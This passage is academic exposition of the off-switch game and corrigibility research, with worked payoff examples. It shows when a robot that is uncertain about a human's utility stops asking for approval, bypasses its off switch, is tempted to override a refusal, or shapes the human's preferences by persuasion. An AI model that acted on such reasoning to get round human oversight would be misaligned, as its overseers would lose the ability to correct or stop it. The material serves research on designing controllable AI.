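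A designer could instead require the robot to ask any competent adult, whatever the expected result. At β = 100, this rule would reduce Alice's payoff by an average of 3.2 per booking, which may be a reasonable loss to accept for control over her own affairs. The loss can be much larger when there is no time to ask or a mistake could kill someone. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) accepts that systems such as self-driving cars may sometimes have to override people for this reason. It also warns that the company behind a system may keep more control over it than the public realises, so an override that looks like the machine's decision may be the company's.

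The objection is a good reason not to use Δ to settle who ought to decide, but if anything it supports the information account of why this robot defers. A robot that deferred because the decision belonged to Alice would ask her at every value of β, but the robot in the game stops asking at β = 66.

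## Listening to the human and handing over the decision

When Rob stops asking at β = 66, Alice's answer still contains some information. By Good's theorem, free information never lowers expected utility, so if deferring were only a way of getting information, it could never be worse than acting at once. Neth explains that Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing later from the same options, but a robot that defers gives up the option of going ahead after Alice says no. Listening to Alice and handing the decision over to her can therefore have different values. Neth also argues that some robots would avoid the information itself, but the problem of the lost option applies even to robots that would seek it.

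### An answer that is occasionally wrong

Neth's example uses the confident version of Rob, whose prior for U is uniform from −10 to 90. Booking the hotel is worth 40, and asking a rational Alice is worth 40.5. Suppose Rob receives the wrong answer with a small probability ε. A bad line might turn "yes" into "no". Engineers could fix the line, but Alice might also be lying, deceiving herself, or refusing for strategic reasons. Neth considers building a robot that ignores these possibilities, but objects that it would do badly at tasks that need an accurate picture of people, such as the board game Diplomacy.

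Asking and then obeying is now worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

| ε | Average U after a yes | Average U after a no | Booking without asking | Asking and obeying | Asking, then choosing freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | −5 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 44.9 | −0.8 | 40 | 40.09 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 44.9 | 2.8 | 40 | 39.68 | 40 |
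| 10% | 44.4 | 20 | 40 | 36.4 | 40 |
| 100% | −5 | 45 | 40 | −0.5 | 40.5 |

At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would book after either answer, so hearing the answer adds nothing to the 40 he gets by booking straight away. A "no" is probably right, since it leaves an 84 per cent chance that Alice would dislike the hotel. But she would dislike it by only 5 on average, and if the "no" is wrong she misses out on 45, so booking still looks worthwhile to Rob.

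In the last row, where the answer is always wrong, doing the opposite is worth 40.5 and obeying is worse than doing nothing.

An error rate of 1.2 per cent may seem high for a simple yes or no. Neth replies that a confident enough robot will stop deferring at any error rate above zero. For a uniform prior from −a to b, with b at least as large as a, the limit is

ε = a² / (a² + b²)

It is 31 per cent for the original prior, which ran from −40 to 60, and only 0.01 per cent for a prior from −1 to 99.

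### When the robot would follow the answer anyway

The table suggests a general rule, which we can derive for any prior and any pattern of errors. Split the expected utility of acting into the part that comes from cases where the human approves and the part that comes from cases where she refuses:

A = Pr(approve) × E[U | approve]

R = Pr(refuse) × E[U | refuse]

Acting without asking is worth A + R, because the robot goes ahead in both kinds of case. Deferring is worth A, and switching off is worth 0. So deferring is at least as good as acting when R ≤ 0, and at least as good as switching off when A ≥ 0. If both answers are possible, deferring is therefore optimal exactly when

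E[U | approve] ≥ 0 and E[U | refuse] ≤ 0

A robot that had already heard the human's answer and was free to ignore it would follow it under the same two conditions. It would act after a "yes" if E[U | approve] was at least zero, and switch off after a "no" if E[U | refuse] was at most zero.

The incentive to defer is then Δ = min(A, −R). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an equivalent formula before they assume anything about how rational the human is. Neth's example is therefore consistent with their mathematics, but it corrects their analogy with Good's theorem.

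We can also separate the two things that happen when a robot defers. A robot that listens and then chooses freely gets max(A, 0) + max(R, 0). Subtracting the value of the best immediate choice gives the value of the information. Having to obey then costs the robot

max(−A, 0) + max(R, 0)

and Δ is the value of the information minus this cost. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the information is worth 0.09 and having to obey costs nothing. At 2 per cent, the information is worth nothing and having to obey costs 0.32.

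The cost is never negative, so the duty to obey never gives the robot a reason to defer. When deferring is optimal, the cost is zero and Δ equals the value of the information. This answers the difficulty that the rules of the game posed for the information account. Neth is right that deferring is not a free observation, but a robot in this game still defers only for the information in the human's answer.

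Neth notes that the robot's behavior also depends on whether the human's answer takes effect automatically. If it does, a robot that expects misleading answers may refuse to ask. If it doesn't, the robot will be willing to ask but may ignore the answer.

Milli and colleagues use the term "autonomy advantage" for the extra value the robot gets by listening to the human instead of handing her the decision. In a single decision this advantage can be zero even if she makes some mistakes, as in the table at 1 per cent. But over many rounds the robot learns enough about her to recognise some of those mistakes.

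### No authority beyond agreement

The same condition limits Alice's refusal in the two-option game, where it works only as evidence. If Rob starts out in favour of booking, her "no" may change his mind. But if it doesn't, he has no reason to let it stop him, and he can foresee this and avoid asking.

This makes Rob's prior much more important. If the human is rational, Rob still defers when the designer gets the prior wrong, as long as the prior allows for the hotel being either good or bad. Neth points out that this is no longer guaranteed once the human's answers can mislead, and that the right prior is presumably as hard to write down as the right reward function.

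Suppose that U for hotels like this one ranges from −40 to 60, but a designer has given Rob the prior from −10 to 90. With an error rate of 2 per cent, asking would be worth 17.5 to Alice on average, and booking is worth 10. Rob books without asking because his prior makes booking look better, and this leaves Alice 7.5 worse off on average.

Neth considers the reply that a robot shouldn't always defer to people whose answers may be wrong, and agrees that Rob is acting rationally given his beliefs. An outside observer can accept the decision too if those beliefs are reasonable, but if they are strange, the same reasoning can lead to a very bad result. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a robot plans to stop climate change in a way that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident in the plan and suspects that people's answers might mislead it, it may go ahead without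 asking.

### Trusting an expert with decisions

Philosophers have studied the same choice, between deciding for yourself and letting somebody better informed decide, as a question about expertise. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. They call this condition Value and compare it to giving the expert power of attorney.

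Despite the legal term, their theory involves no conflict of interest, because it combines the expert's probabilities with your own utilities. The expert can be a person, your current evidence, or the objective chances of events. If the expert is your future self after a free observation, Value holds under the assumptions of Good's theorem.

Their central theorem says that Value is equivalent to a condition on beliefs, which they call Total Trust. For every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

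E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

Here E is your own expectation. If you learned that the expert's estimate was at least t, your estimate would be at least t. The condition also implies that if you learned the expert's estimate was at most t, yours would be at most t.

An example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose a surveyor might value a house at 100 or more, but if you learned that they had, you would expect the house to be worth only 90. This violates Total Trust. Now suppose you have a choice between the house and a payment of 99, and the surveyor's estimate cannot fall between 99 and 100. The surveyor would choose the house whenever the estimate was 100 or more, and in those cases you would expect to get 90. You would do better to take the 99 every time, so you wouldn't let the surveyor decide.

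The other half shows that if there is any decision you would rather make yourself, Total Trust must fail for some quantity. Dorst and colleagues find that quantity by looking at the difference in payoff between one of the options and whatever the expert would choose.

If we treat Alice's "yes" as an estimate that U is zero or more and her "no" as an estimate that it is below zero, the condition for deferring in the off-switch game is Total Trust for one quantity, U, and one threshold, zero. Rob doesn't have to trust Alice about anything else. Dorst and colleagues say most real deference is similarly limited, since people trust a weather forecaster about the weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. For deference limited to one question, they prove that willingness to hand over decisions implies trust, and they conjecture the converse.

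They also connect trust with accuracy. You totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if you expect it to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Doing better on one measure isn't enough. In Neth's example with an error rate of 2 per cent, Alice is right 98 per cent of the time, while Rob's policy of always booking is right only 90 per cent of the time. But her mistakes lose 0.82 on average and Rob's lose 0.5, because hers mostly involve turning down good hotels.

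Trusting someone with a decision doesn't require agreeing with all of their opinions. To adapt an example from Dorst and colleagues, suppose a hotel is worth 45 to Alice if it is quiet and −55 if it is noisy, and Rob thinks the two are equally likely. There is a one in four chance that Alice knows it is quiet and a one in four chance that she knows it is noisy. Otherwise she is 60 per cent confident that it is quiet, but Rob thinks she should be 50 per cent confident.

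| How they decide | Value to Alice |
|---|---|
| Rob decides without asking | 0 |
| Alice decides | 8.75 |
| Rob hears how confident Alice is, then decides | 11.25 |

Rob would let Alice decide rather than choose without her. If he heard only "yes", he would follow it, because the hotel is worth about 11.7 on average when she approves. But if he also heard that she was only 60 per cent confident, he would overrule her. So a robot that can detect more than the answer itself, such as hesitation in Alice's voice, may have less reason to obey her.

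### Obeying an answer the robot disagrees with

With more than two options, a robot can have a reason to accept an arrangement where it sometimes obeys against its own judgement. Suppose Alice can choose the Grand, the Plaza or neither, and Rob thinks each choice is equally likely. If she chooses a hotel, it is worth 30 to her and the other is worth −30. If she chooses neither, the Grand would still be worth 6 on average, because she sometimes says no only out of tiredness.

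Letting her choose is worth 20 to Rob, while booking the Grand, his best choice without asking, is worth only 2. Rob therefore prefers to hand over the whole decision, even though he would rather book the Grand when she says "neither". If he could break the arrangement at that point, he would, and the arrangement would then be worth 22 to him.

Something has to make Rob keep his promise to defer, and Theorem 1 doesn't provide it, because the off-switch game has no move for breaking that promise. This is harmless with a rational human, but with a fallible one Rob is more tempted to act without permission after the answer than before it. In Neth's example at 2 per cent, having to obey lowers Rob's expected payoff by 0.32 before he asks, but after a refusal he could gain 2.8 by booking anyway. A penalty of 1 for going ahead without permission would persuade him to ask, but not to obey a refusal.

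A switch that the robot cannot disable would remove the need for a promise, because Alice could stop Rob whether or not he agreed. Δ would then measure only how much Rob stood to gain or lose by bypassing the switch. The small, verified shutdown module that Carey prefers is such a design.

Other designs make obedience a requirement in its own right. *Human Control* (2023) separates obedience from vigilance. The system is obedient if it always shuts down when the human asks, and the human is vigilant if she asks whenever letting it continue has negative expected utility. Vigilance depends on her judgement, but the system has to obey however good that judgement is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps safety goals separate from the task reward and makes them dominate it. If obeying Alice came before any amount of U, Rob would obey at every error rate in the table.

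*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two approaches besides uncertainty that aim to remove a reason to resist shutdown. One changes the reward so that the system is indifferent to being shut down, and the other makes it behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts shutdown, even if it isn't trying to maximise the human's utility.

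A robot might also care about the request itself. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to, because it also prefers obeying to disobeying. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and that it also gives an AI system that respects people's wishes a reason to stop. This second reason could remain even if the evidence doesn't convince the system.

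But a preference like the dog's may not be enough if the robot can avoid hearing the order. Suppose Rob counts disobeying a refusal as a loss of 5. At an error rate of 2 per cent, he would obey Alice if she said no, because booking anyway would gain only 2.8. But asking and obeying is worth 39.68, and booking without asking is worth 40, so he would book before she could refuse unless he also had a reason not to prevent her refusal.

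Designers can have good reason to require a robot to obey even when its own calculation favours disobeying. Anthropic asks its AI model Claude to put not undermining human oversight above even its ethical values, because mistaken beliefs can lead current models to behave harmfully. In the hotel example, a rule that made Rob ask and obey would leave Alice 0.32 worse off on average if his prior was right, but about 7.5 better off if the true range was −40 to 60. A designer who thought the second case had more than about a 4 per cent chance of being true should therefore impose the rule. Rob could not reach this conclusion himself, because his prior gives no probability to values of U below −10.

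## Assumptions about the robot's reasoning that the result inherits

If Theorem 1 is a result about the value of information, changing the assumptions of Good's theorem should affect both results. Good's theorem assumes a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalization. It also assumes that the information is free and that the states of the world do not depend on the choice. Neth doubts that real AI systems will maximise expected utility or be certain how they will update, and argues that a robot with no incentive to learn Alice's preferences may not defer to her. This is a serious problem if Alice makes mistakes, but if she never does, Theorem 1 still holds under some of the changes that make Good's theorem fail.

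### A robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes

Many people care more about the worst case than expected utility theory allows. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, which starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in turn. For three outcomes u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, the formula is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and p₃ is the probability of getting u₃. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², an improvement with a 50% chance of happening gets a weight of only 1/4.

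Campbell-Moore and Salow's *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) shows how someone like this can refuse free evidence. Suppose she holds one of 100 lottery tickets and can choose between a certain $1,000 and a gamble. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility and r(x) = x², the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1 to her. She therefore takes the certain $1,000, although the gamble pays $1,090 on average.

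Now suppose she can find out, before choosing, whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. If it is, the gamble offers a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which is worth about 1,653 to her, so she will take it. Finding out therefore gives her the same payoffs as the gamble, which she values at only 990.1, so by her own standard she does better not to find out.

Buchak's explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that evidence can mislead people into a worse choice, and the possible gains don't always make up for this risk. They always do for someone who maximises expected utility. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that a person who could stick to an earlier plan would also avoid the problem, because she could look at the evidence and still take the certain $1,000.

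The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. Suppose the hotel is worth 60 to Alice with probability 0.3 and −40 with probability 0.7. The table compares a Rob who maximises expected utility with one who uses r(x) = x².

| Rob's choice | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | −10 | −31 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask Alice, who is never wrong | 18 | 5.4 |
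| Ask Alice, who is wrong 10% of the time | 13.4 | −1.0 |

If Alice is wrong one time in ten, the risk-weighted Rob does nothing instead of asking her, even though he would follow her answer if he heard it. After a "yes" there is a 79 per cent chance that the hotel is good, and booking has a risk-weighted value of about 23. Being willing to follow either answer is enough to make deferring optimal for a robot that maximises expected utility, but not for this one. He stops asking once Alice's error rate passes about 8 per cent, whereas a Rob who maximises expected utility would keep asking up to 39 per cent.

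In this example the robot switches itself off, which isn't a dangerous failure. But suppose that carrying on has a known result, while shutdown would be either 60 better or 40 worse, with the same probabilities as before. The roles are now reversed, so the risk-weighted robot carries on without asking. Setting the utility of shutdown to zero in every case makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected utility, but it can change what a risk-weighted robot does, because that robot's choice depends on whether acting or shutdown is the gamble.

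The table also shows that the risk-weighted Rob does ask an Alice who is never wrong. Schlee (1990) proved in *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory* that perfect information never has negative value in a closely related theory, although imperfect information can. *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) extends the result for perfect information to any agent that satisfies a weak dominance condition. Deferring to a rational human never gives a lower payoff than acting or switching off, so a robot doesn't need to maximise expected utility to see the advantage of deferring. An unusual attitude to risk can therefore stop a robot from deferring only when the human is fallible.

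### Imprecise probabilities and doubts about updating

Neth also considers robots that don't assign exact probabilities. Designers might want such a robot when there is too little evidence to justify exact probabilities. It could compare options by the lowest expected utility each might have. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, explains why such rules can also lead an agent to refuse evidence, using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

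Suppose you can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". The chance of winning is two-thirds with the first bet, but could be as low as one-third with the second, so you prefer "black or yellow". If you learned that the ball wasn't yellow, you would switch to red, because there might be no black balls. If you learned that it was yellow, both bets would win. Learning whether the ball is yellow would therefore leave you with the payoffs of "red or yellow", so you would rather not know. Again, the problem doesn't arise if Alice is rational, because deferring to her then has at least as high an expected utility as acting or switching off under all the probabilities that Rob considers.

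Even someone who maximises expected utility with exact probabilities can have reason to avoid information if she doubts that she will update correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth gives the example of Ann, who can see one toss of a possibly biased coin before betting on the next. If she sees heads, she should think that the next toss has a two-thirds chance of heads. A small bet that wins or loses 1 would then have an expected gain of 1/3. But she might overreact, become 95 per cent sure of heads, and choose a large bet that wins 2 or loses 10, which by her present standards has an expected loss of 2. (Neth's figure is 90 per cent, at which the two bets would look equally good to Ann.)

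If Ann refuses to look, she makes no bet and gets 0. She should refuse if she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven. This holds even if she would in fact update perfectly, because what matters is whether she is certain that she will. Neth proves that if she has any doubt about this, there is some choice in which she should refuse free information, provided her errors are unrelated to which option is best.

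An advanced AI system would have reasons to doubt its own future reasoning. Neth points out that exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and that any physical system can malfunction. But these doubts matter in the off-switch game only if Rob makes a further choice after hearing Alice's answer. If her answer takes effect automatically, Rob's later beliefs don't affect what happens. A robot with such doubts might even prefer this arrangement.

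Designers could avoid building robots that are unusually sensitive to risk or ambiguity. Neth considers this reasonable, but replies that many people have these attitudes and may want an AI system to share them. If Alice especially dreads a terrible hotel, a Rob who maximises expected utility will take risks for her that she would have refused. This response also does little to address doubts about updating. Designers can choose a decision rule, but they cannot guarantee that a physical machine will always follow it, so a robot built to be certain of its own compliance could have a false belief.

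### When asking changes the options or the odds

If asking uses up Alice's time, that loss offsets some of the information's value, so Rob has less reason to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* concludes that a person who wants to preserve the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages.

Delay can also remove an option. Suppose someone else might take the last room while Rob waits for Alice's reply. Under the original prior, from −40 to 60, asking is still better than booking immediately unless the chance of losing the room is above 44 per cent. Under the confident prior, from −10 to 90, a chance of just over 1.2 per cent is enough to make Rob book without asking.

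Good's theorem also assumes that the choice neither affects the state of the world nor provides evidence about it. Suppose Rob's records show that hotels were good 20 per cent of the time when he asked and 80 per cent of the time when he booked without asking, and nothing else he knows explains the pattern. Evidential decision theory values an option by what choosing it would indicate about the world. If a good hotel is worth 60 and a bad one −40, asking a rational Alice is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12, while booking without asking is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40. An evidential Rob would therefore book without asking, even though Alice never makes a mistake.

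Asking doesn't make the hotel any worse, so a causal decision theorist would use the same probability for both options. If that probability were a half, asking would be worth 30 and booking 10. Pettigrew describes a theorem by Michael Nielsen about theories that value an option by supposing that the agent chooses it. Among these theories, only a particular causal family guarantees that free evidence has non-negative value. In that family, supposing that the agent takes an option means moving the probability of each possible world to worlds where the agent takes it. Evidential decision theory is not in this family.

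### When asking changes what the human wants

Rob's question could also affect Alice's preferences. Neth sets this possibility aside but notes that it may turn out to be important. Such an effect would violate the assumption that learning doesn't change the stakes, and even a causal decision theorist would have to take it into account.

Suppose U is uniform from −40 to 60 before Rob asks, but the way he presents the hotel makes Alice like it 20 more or 20 less. She approves if her new utility is zero or more. Booking without asking doesn't change her preferences and is worth 10 on average.

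| Effect of asking | Chance that Alice approves | Value of asking by her new preferences | Value of asking by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 18 | 18 |
| She likes the hotel 20 more | 80% | 32 | 16 |
| She likes the hotel 20 less | 40% | 8 | 16 |

If Rob counts her new preferences, he won't ask when the question would put her off, because 8 is less than 10. Theorem 1 therefore fails here even though Alice is rational and Rob maximises expected utility. If he counts her original preferences, he asks in all three cases, but her answer is less useful to him when the question has influenced it.

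Persuasion can also give Rob a reason to ask when he has nothing to learn. Suppose he is certain that the hotel is worth −10 to Alice, but knows that asking would raise this to 10. She would then approve, and Rob would gain 10 by her new preferences. The value of information can't explain this incentive, since Rob already knows what she will say. A conflict of interest in the usual sense can't explain it either, because Rob still cares only about satisfying her preferences.

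Neth cites Russell's worry that social media algorithms have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy, and adds that a working off switch wouldn't solve it. If Rob can persuade Alice to approve whatever he proposes, he has no reason to disable the switch. To rule this out, designers would have to decide which of her preferences count, a question the off-switch game leaves open.

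### Uncertainty about one's own values

The game also assumes that Alice already knows what she wants. London and Mohseni study people who are still working out what they want. In their model, a person refines an option by dividing it into more specific versions and assigning a value to each.

Suppose Alice values a stay at the hotel at 10. On reflection, she might distinguish a garden room, worth 40 to her, from a street-facing room, worth −20. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 10. But once she has noticed the difference, she can choose the garden room, so reflection gains her 30.

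London and Mohseni prove that refining the best available option has strictly positive expected value under two main assumptions. The person's current value for the option must equal the average value she expects it to have after reflection, and she must think that its more specific versions might differ in value. The proof works because the higher of two unequal numbers is greater than any average that gives some weight to both. If reflection has a fixed cost and she expects each refinement to add less than the one before, she should continue until the next one would add less than it costs.

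This conclusion is stronger than Good's because refinement gives the person new options. In the off-switch game, Alice can only approve or refuse. If Rob is going to book a room at random, noticing that she prefers one facing the garden doesn't help her, since the booking is still worth 10 on average. It would help her only if she could answer "yes, if it faces the garden".

New options can help in conflicts too. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange, until they realise one needs the seeds and the other the rind. They prove that refinement has positive expected value in some games where the usual guarantees about information do not hold, as long as the players think it might reveal outcomes they both prefer.

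Rob's uncertainty in the original game is different, because he can learn about U without gaining any new options. It is closer to the uncertainty in earlier work by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, who treat a person's values as an unknown quantity that the person learns about by ordinary updating. London and Mohseni contrast that work with their own. If Alice hasn't yet thought about the difference between the rooms, Rob cannot simply find out her answer, but his question might prompt her to work it out.

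The assumption about average values also separates reflection from the kind of persuasion in the table. Alice cannot expect that thinking about the hotel will make her like it 20 more, because if she did, she would already value it more. But this assumption applies only to Alice's own expectations. Rob might predict a change in her preferences that she doesn't foresee, and choose his question to bring it about.

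## When the robot knows things the human does not

In the original off-switch game, the robot knows nothing that the human doesn't know. Real systems often know more than their users about their next actions. A coding assistant, for example, may have read thousands of files that its user has never opened. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extend the game to such cases and find that a robot can have a reason to bypass its off switch even when it shares the human's goal and the human reasons perfectly.

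### A game with private information on both sides

The extended game has three steps.

1. Chance picks a state of the world, S, from a prior that both players know. The action has utility U(S) in that state.
2. The human and the robot each make a private observation, which may tell them something about S.
3. They then play the original game, each using their own observation.

As before, asking carries no penalty and both players receive the same payoff. The utility of shutdown can now depend on the state, but it is zero in every example below except the last. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of rules, one for each player, that gives the highest expected payoff, as in team theory.

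"Rational" has a weaker meaning here. For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a rational human has to know whether U is at least zero. In the extended game, she only has to make the best choice she can with what she knows, so she can be rational and still be wrong. The new results therefore don't contradict Theorem 1.

In the first example, a woman wants a robot to delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The robot has some code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

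| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes an old computer, while legacy code on a new computer only fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the robot always asks. Its request then gives her no information about the code. She refuses on version 1.0 because running the code is worth −1 on average, and she approves on version 2.0 because it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

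If the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and the human follows the same rule as before, the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Every other pair of rules has a lower expected payoff, so under the best pair the robot acts without asking her half the time.

Deferring to a fallible human is best when the action would be worth at least zero on average after a "yes" and at most zero after a "no". The same condition explains this result, except that here the robot has to check it separately for each kind of code.

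| Code | U if she says yes | U if she says no | Robot's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | −1 | 3 | Run it |
| Modern | 5 | −5 | Ask |

If the code is legacy, she approves it on the computer where it fails and refuses it on the computer where it works. The robot can still learn from her answer which version she has, but it has to carry out that answer, which is wrong in both cases.

The human would answer correctly if she knew which code the robot had. When the robot asks only about modern code, she can infer from each request that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues therefore describe deferring as a form of implicit communication. If the robot could tell her which code it had, it could defer every time, and the expected payoff would rise to 2.

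### Better information can mean less deference

If the robot's observation adds nothing to what the human already knows, the two players lose nothing by having the robot always defer. The original game is an example, because the human knows U and the robot has no private information. If the human's observation adds nothing to what the robot already knows, they lose nothing by having the robot never defer. Both results hold even if neither player knows the full state.

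Most situations lie between these extremes, and there the effect of information on the payoff differs from its effect on deference.

The effect on the payoff is what Good's theorem would lead one to expect. Giving either player more information never lowers the expected payoff of the best pair of rules. Garber and colleagues derive this from a 2010 theorem by Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya, which extends Blackwell's comparison of experiments to players with common interests. One set of observations counts as less informative than another if it is the same set with noise added to each player's observation separately. (The noise may depend on a random signal that both players share.)

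The noise has to be separate because mixing the two observations can help. Suppose two dials each show 1 or 2 at random, and an action is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If each player sees one dial, they can average at most 0.75. If the human sees only whether the dials differ, and the robot sees nothing, they can average 1. The second arrangement gives them less information in total, but it gives the useful part to the person who decides.

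Deference does not follow this rule. A variant of the file example has three versions of the operating system and two kinds of code, again all equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the woman can see only the first digit of her version number. Running the code on a version 1 system is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses on version 1 and approves on version 2.0. The robot does best by asking every time, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

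If she can see the whole number, she does better by approving on version 1.1 as well. That is right for code B, but with code A she would now refuse on 1.0, where it works, and approve on 1.1, where it does harm. The robot therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The expected payoff rises to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the robot had kept asking about both. The extra information makes her better off, even though the robot now defers to her half as often.

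Giving the robot less information can also make it defer less. In Garber and colleagues' example, a robot offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. Its fixes always help a novice, but they help an expert only when there are many bugs. A robot that can distinguish "few", "some" and "many" bugs asks first when there are "few" or "some" and goes ahead without asking when there are "many". If it can't tell "some" from "many", it goes ahead in both cases, because going ahead is better on average than asking.

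Letting the players send more messages can't lower their best possible payoff, because they can ignore the extra ones. If the robot has enough messages to report everything it has seen, it can always defer to the human without loss. But a robot that can send only a few messages may defer less than one that can send none.

Garber and colleagues show this with a game that has two rare situations and a common one, which only the robot can tell apart. With no messages, the robot asks in all three. With a choice of two messages, it can use one for each rare situation, where the human needs to know exactly what is going on, and act without asking in the common one. A third message would let it ask every time again. (With their exact payoffs, a plan that always asks is equally good when there are two messages. A slightly higher payoff in one cell breaks the tie, and the table below includes that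 change.)

| Change | Shared payoff | How often the robot defers |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees the full version number | Rises from 1 to 1.33 | Falls from 100% to 50% |
| Robot can't tell "some" bugs from "many" | Falls from 1.83 to 1.67 | Falls from 67% to 33% |
| Robot gains a choice of two messages (each rare situation has a 5% chance) | Rises from 7.5 to 9.9 | Falls from 100% to 10% |
| Human loses a yes-or-no message | Falls from 1.3 to 1 | Falls from 40% to 20% |

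In the first three rows, the robot acts instead of asking. In the last row, it switches itself off instead of asking, so less deference doesn't always mean more resistance to shutdown.

Garber and colleagues worry about a robot that bypasses its switch, even if it does so only when this benefits the human on average, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what she cares about. Maximising it could then be a mistake. They leave open how often cases like theirs arise outside constructed examples.

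### A warning that the operator ignores

The robot in the file example avoids asking because the human's answer would be wrong. A robot can also stay silent because the human would ignore its warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound. The operator on the floor can't see this, but she knows how much she values each possible outcome.

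| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is broken | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| The item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | 200 | 0% | 15% |
| 30 per cent faster | 500 | 0% | 80% |
| Average value | | −840 | 430 |

The robot can either go ahead or ask. Asking costs the team 100, and stopping the robot after it has asked costs nothing. There is a 30 per cent chance that the bracket is broken, so without further information the operator values the grasp at

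0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

This is positive, so she is inclined to trust the robot. She would want to stop it only if she thought the chance of a broken bracket was above 430/1270, or about 34 per cent.

Suppose the bracket is broken and the robot knows it. If the operator doesn't treat a question as evidence, she will approve the grasp when the robot asks. Asking would lower the result by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, with an average result of −840.

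Now suppose they have agreed that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. A question then raises the operator's estimate of the danger from 30 per cent to 100 per cent, and she stops the grasp. The robot isn't sure that she would want to, because it thinks there is an even chance that she is a different kind of operator, one who doesn't lose from the grasp even if the bracket is broken. Compared with always going ahead, the agreement gains

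0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

on average. Asking about a broken bracket is worthwhile as long as the robot gives at least a 12 per cent chance (100/840) to her being the kind of operator who would stop it. The prior chance of a broken bracket affects how much the team gains, but not whether the robot should ask.

The robot's question works as a warning only because the robot doesn't ask it when the bracket is sound. If the robot asked every time, the question wouldn't change the operator's estimate of 30 per cent, and she would go on approving.

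Nobody has to enforce the agreement. If the operator stops the robot whenever it asks, a robot with a sound bracket has no reason to ask, since it would lose a good grasp as well as the 100. But the bad arrangement is stable too. If she approves everything, the robot has no reason to ask, so she never finds out that her rule is bad. Both players would prefer the first arrangement, but neither can reach it alone. Tong recommends designing the interface so that the operator can recognise a question as a warning.

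Some of the harm in this example comes from the rules of the game, which don't let the robot cancel the grasp on its own. If it could switch itself off, as it can in the off-switch game, it would do that instead of going ahead with a broken bracket, unless the other kind of operator valued the grasp at more than 840.

Tong also considers repeated rounds. In the warehouse, one bad grasp is enough to change the operator's mind. Even a normal pick, the mildest result of a broken bracket, raises her estimate of the danger to 46 per cent, which is above her threshold. The robot can instead ask before she is ready to listen, so that she takes the danger seriously next time. This is better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop the grasp is above 12 per cent divided by the discount factor, which is the weight the team gives to the next round relative to this one. But the first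 grasp still goes ahead, and in the warehouse she would have learned enough from its outcome anyway. An early warning is more useful where the results of an action are harder to interpret.

### Information whose value depends on the other player

These failures don't support the agency explanation. The robot has private information, as the agent in an economic model typically does, but it has no reason to hide or distort it. In the advertising example, by contrast, the branch manager's reports are vague because the manager wants to spend more than head office does. The robot in the file example would name the code if it could, but the rules let it communicate only by asking or not asking. The warehouse team needs only an agreed meaning for the question, not a contract or penalty.

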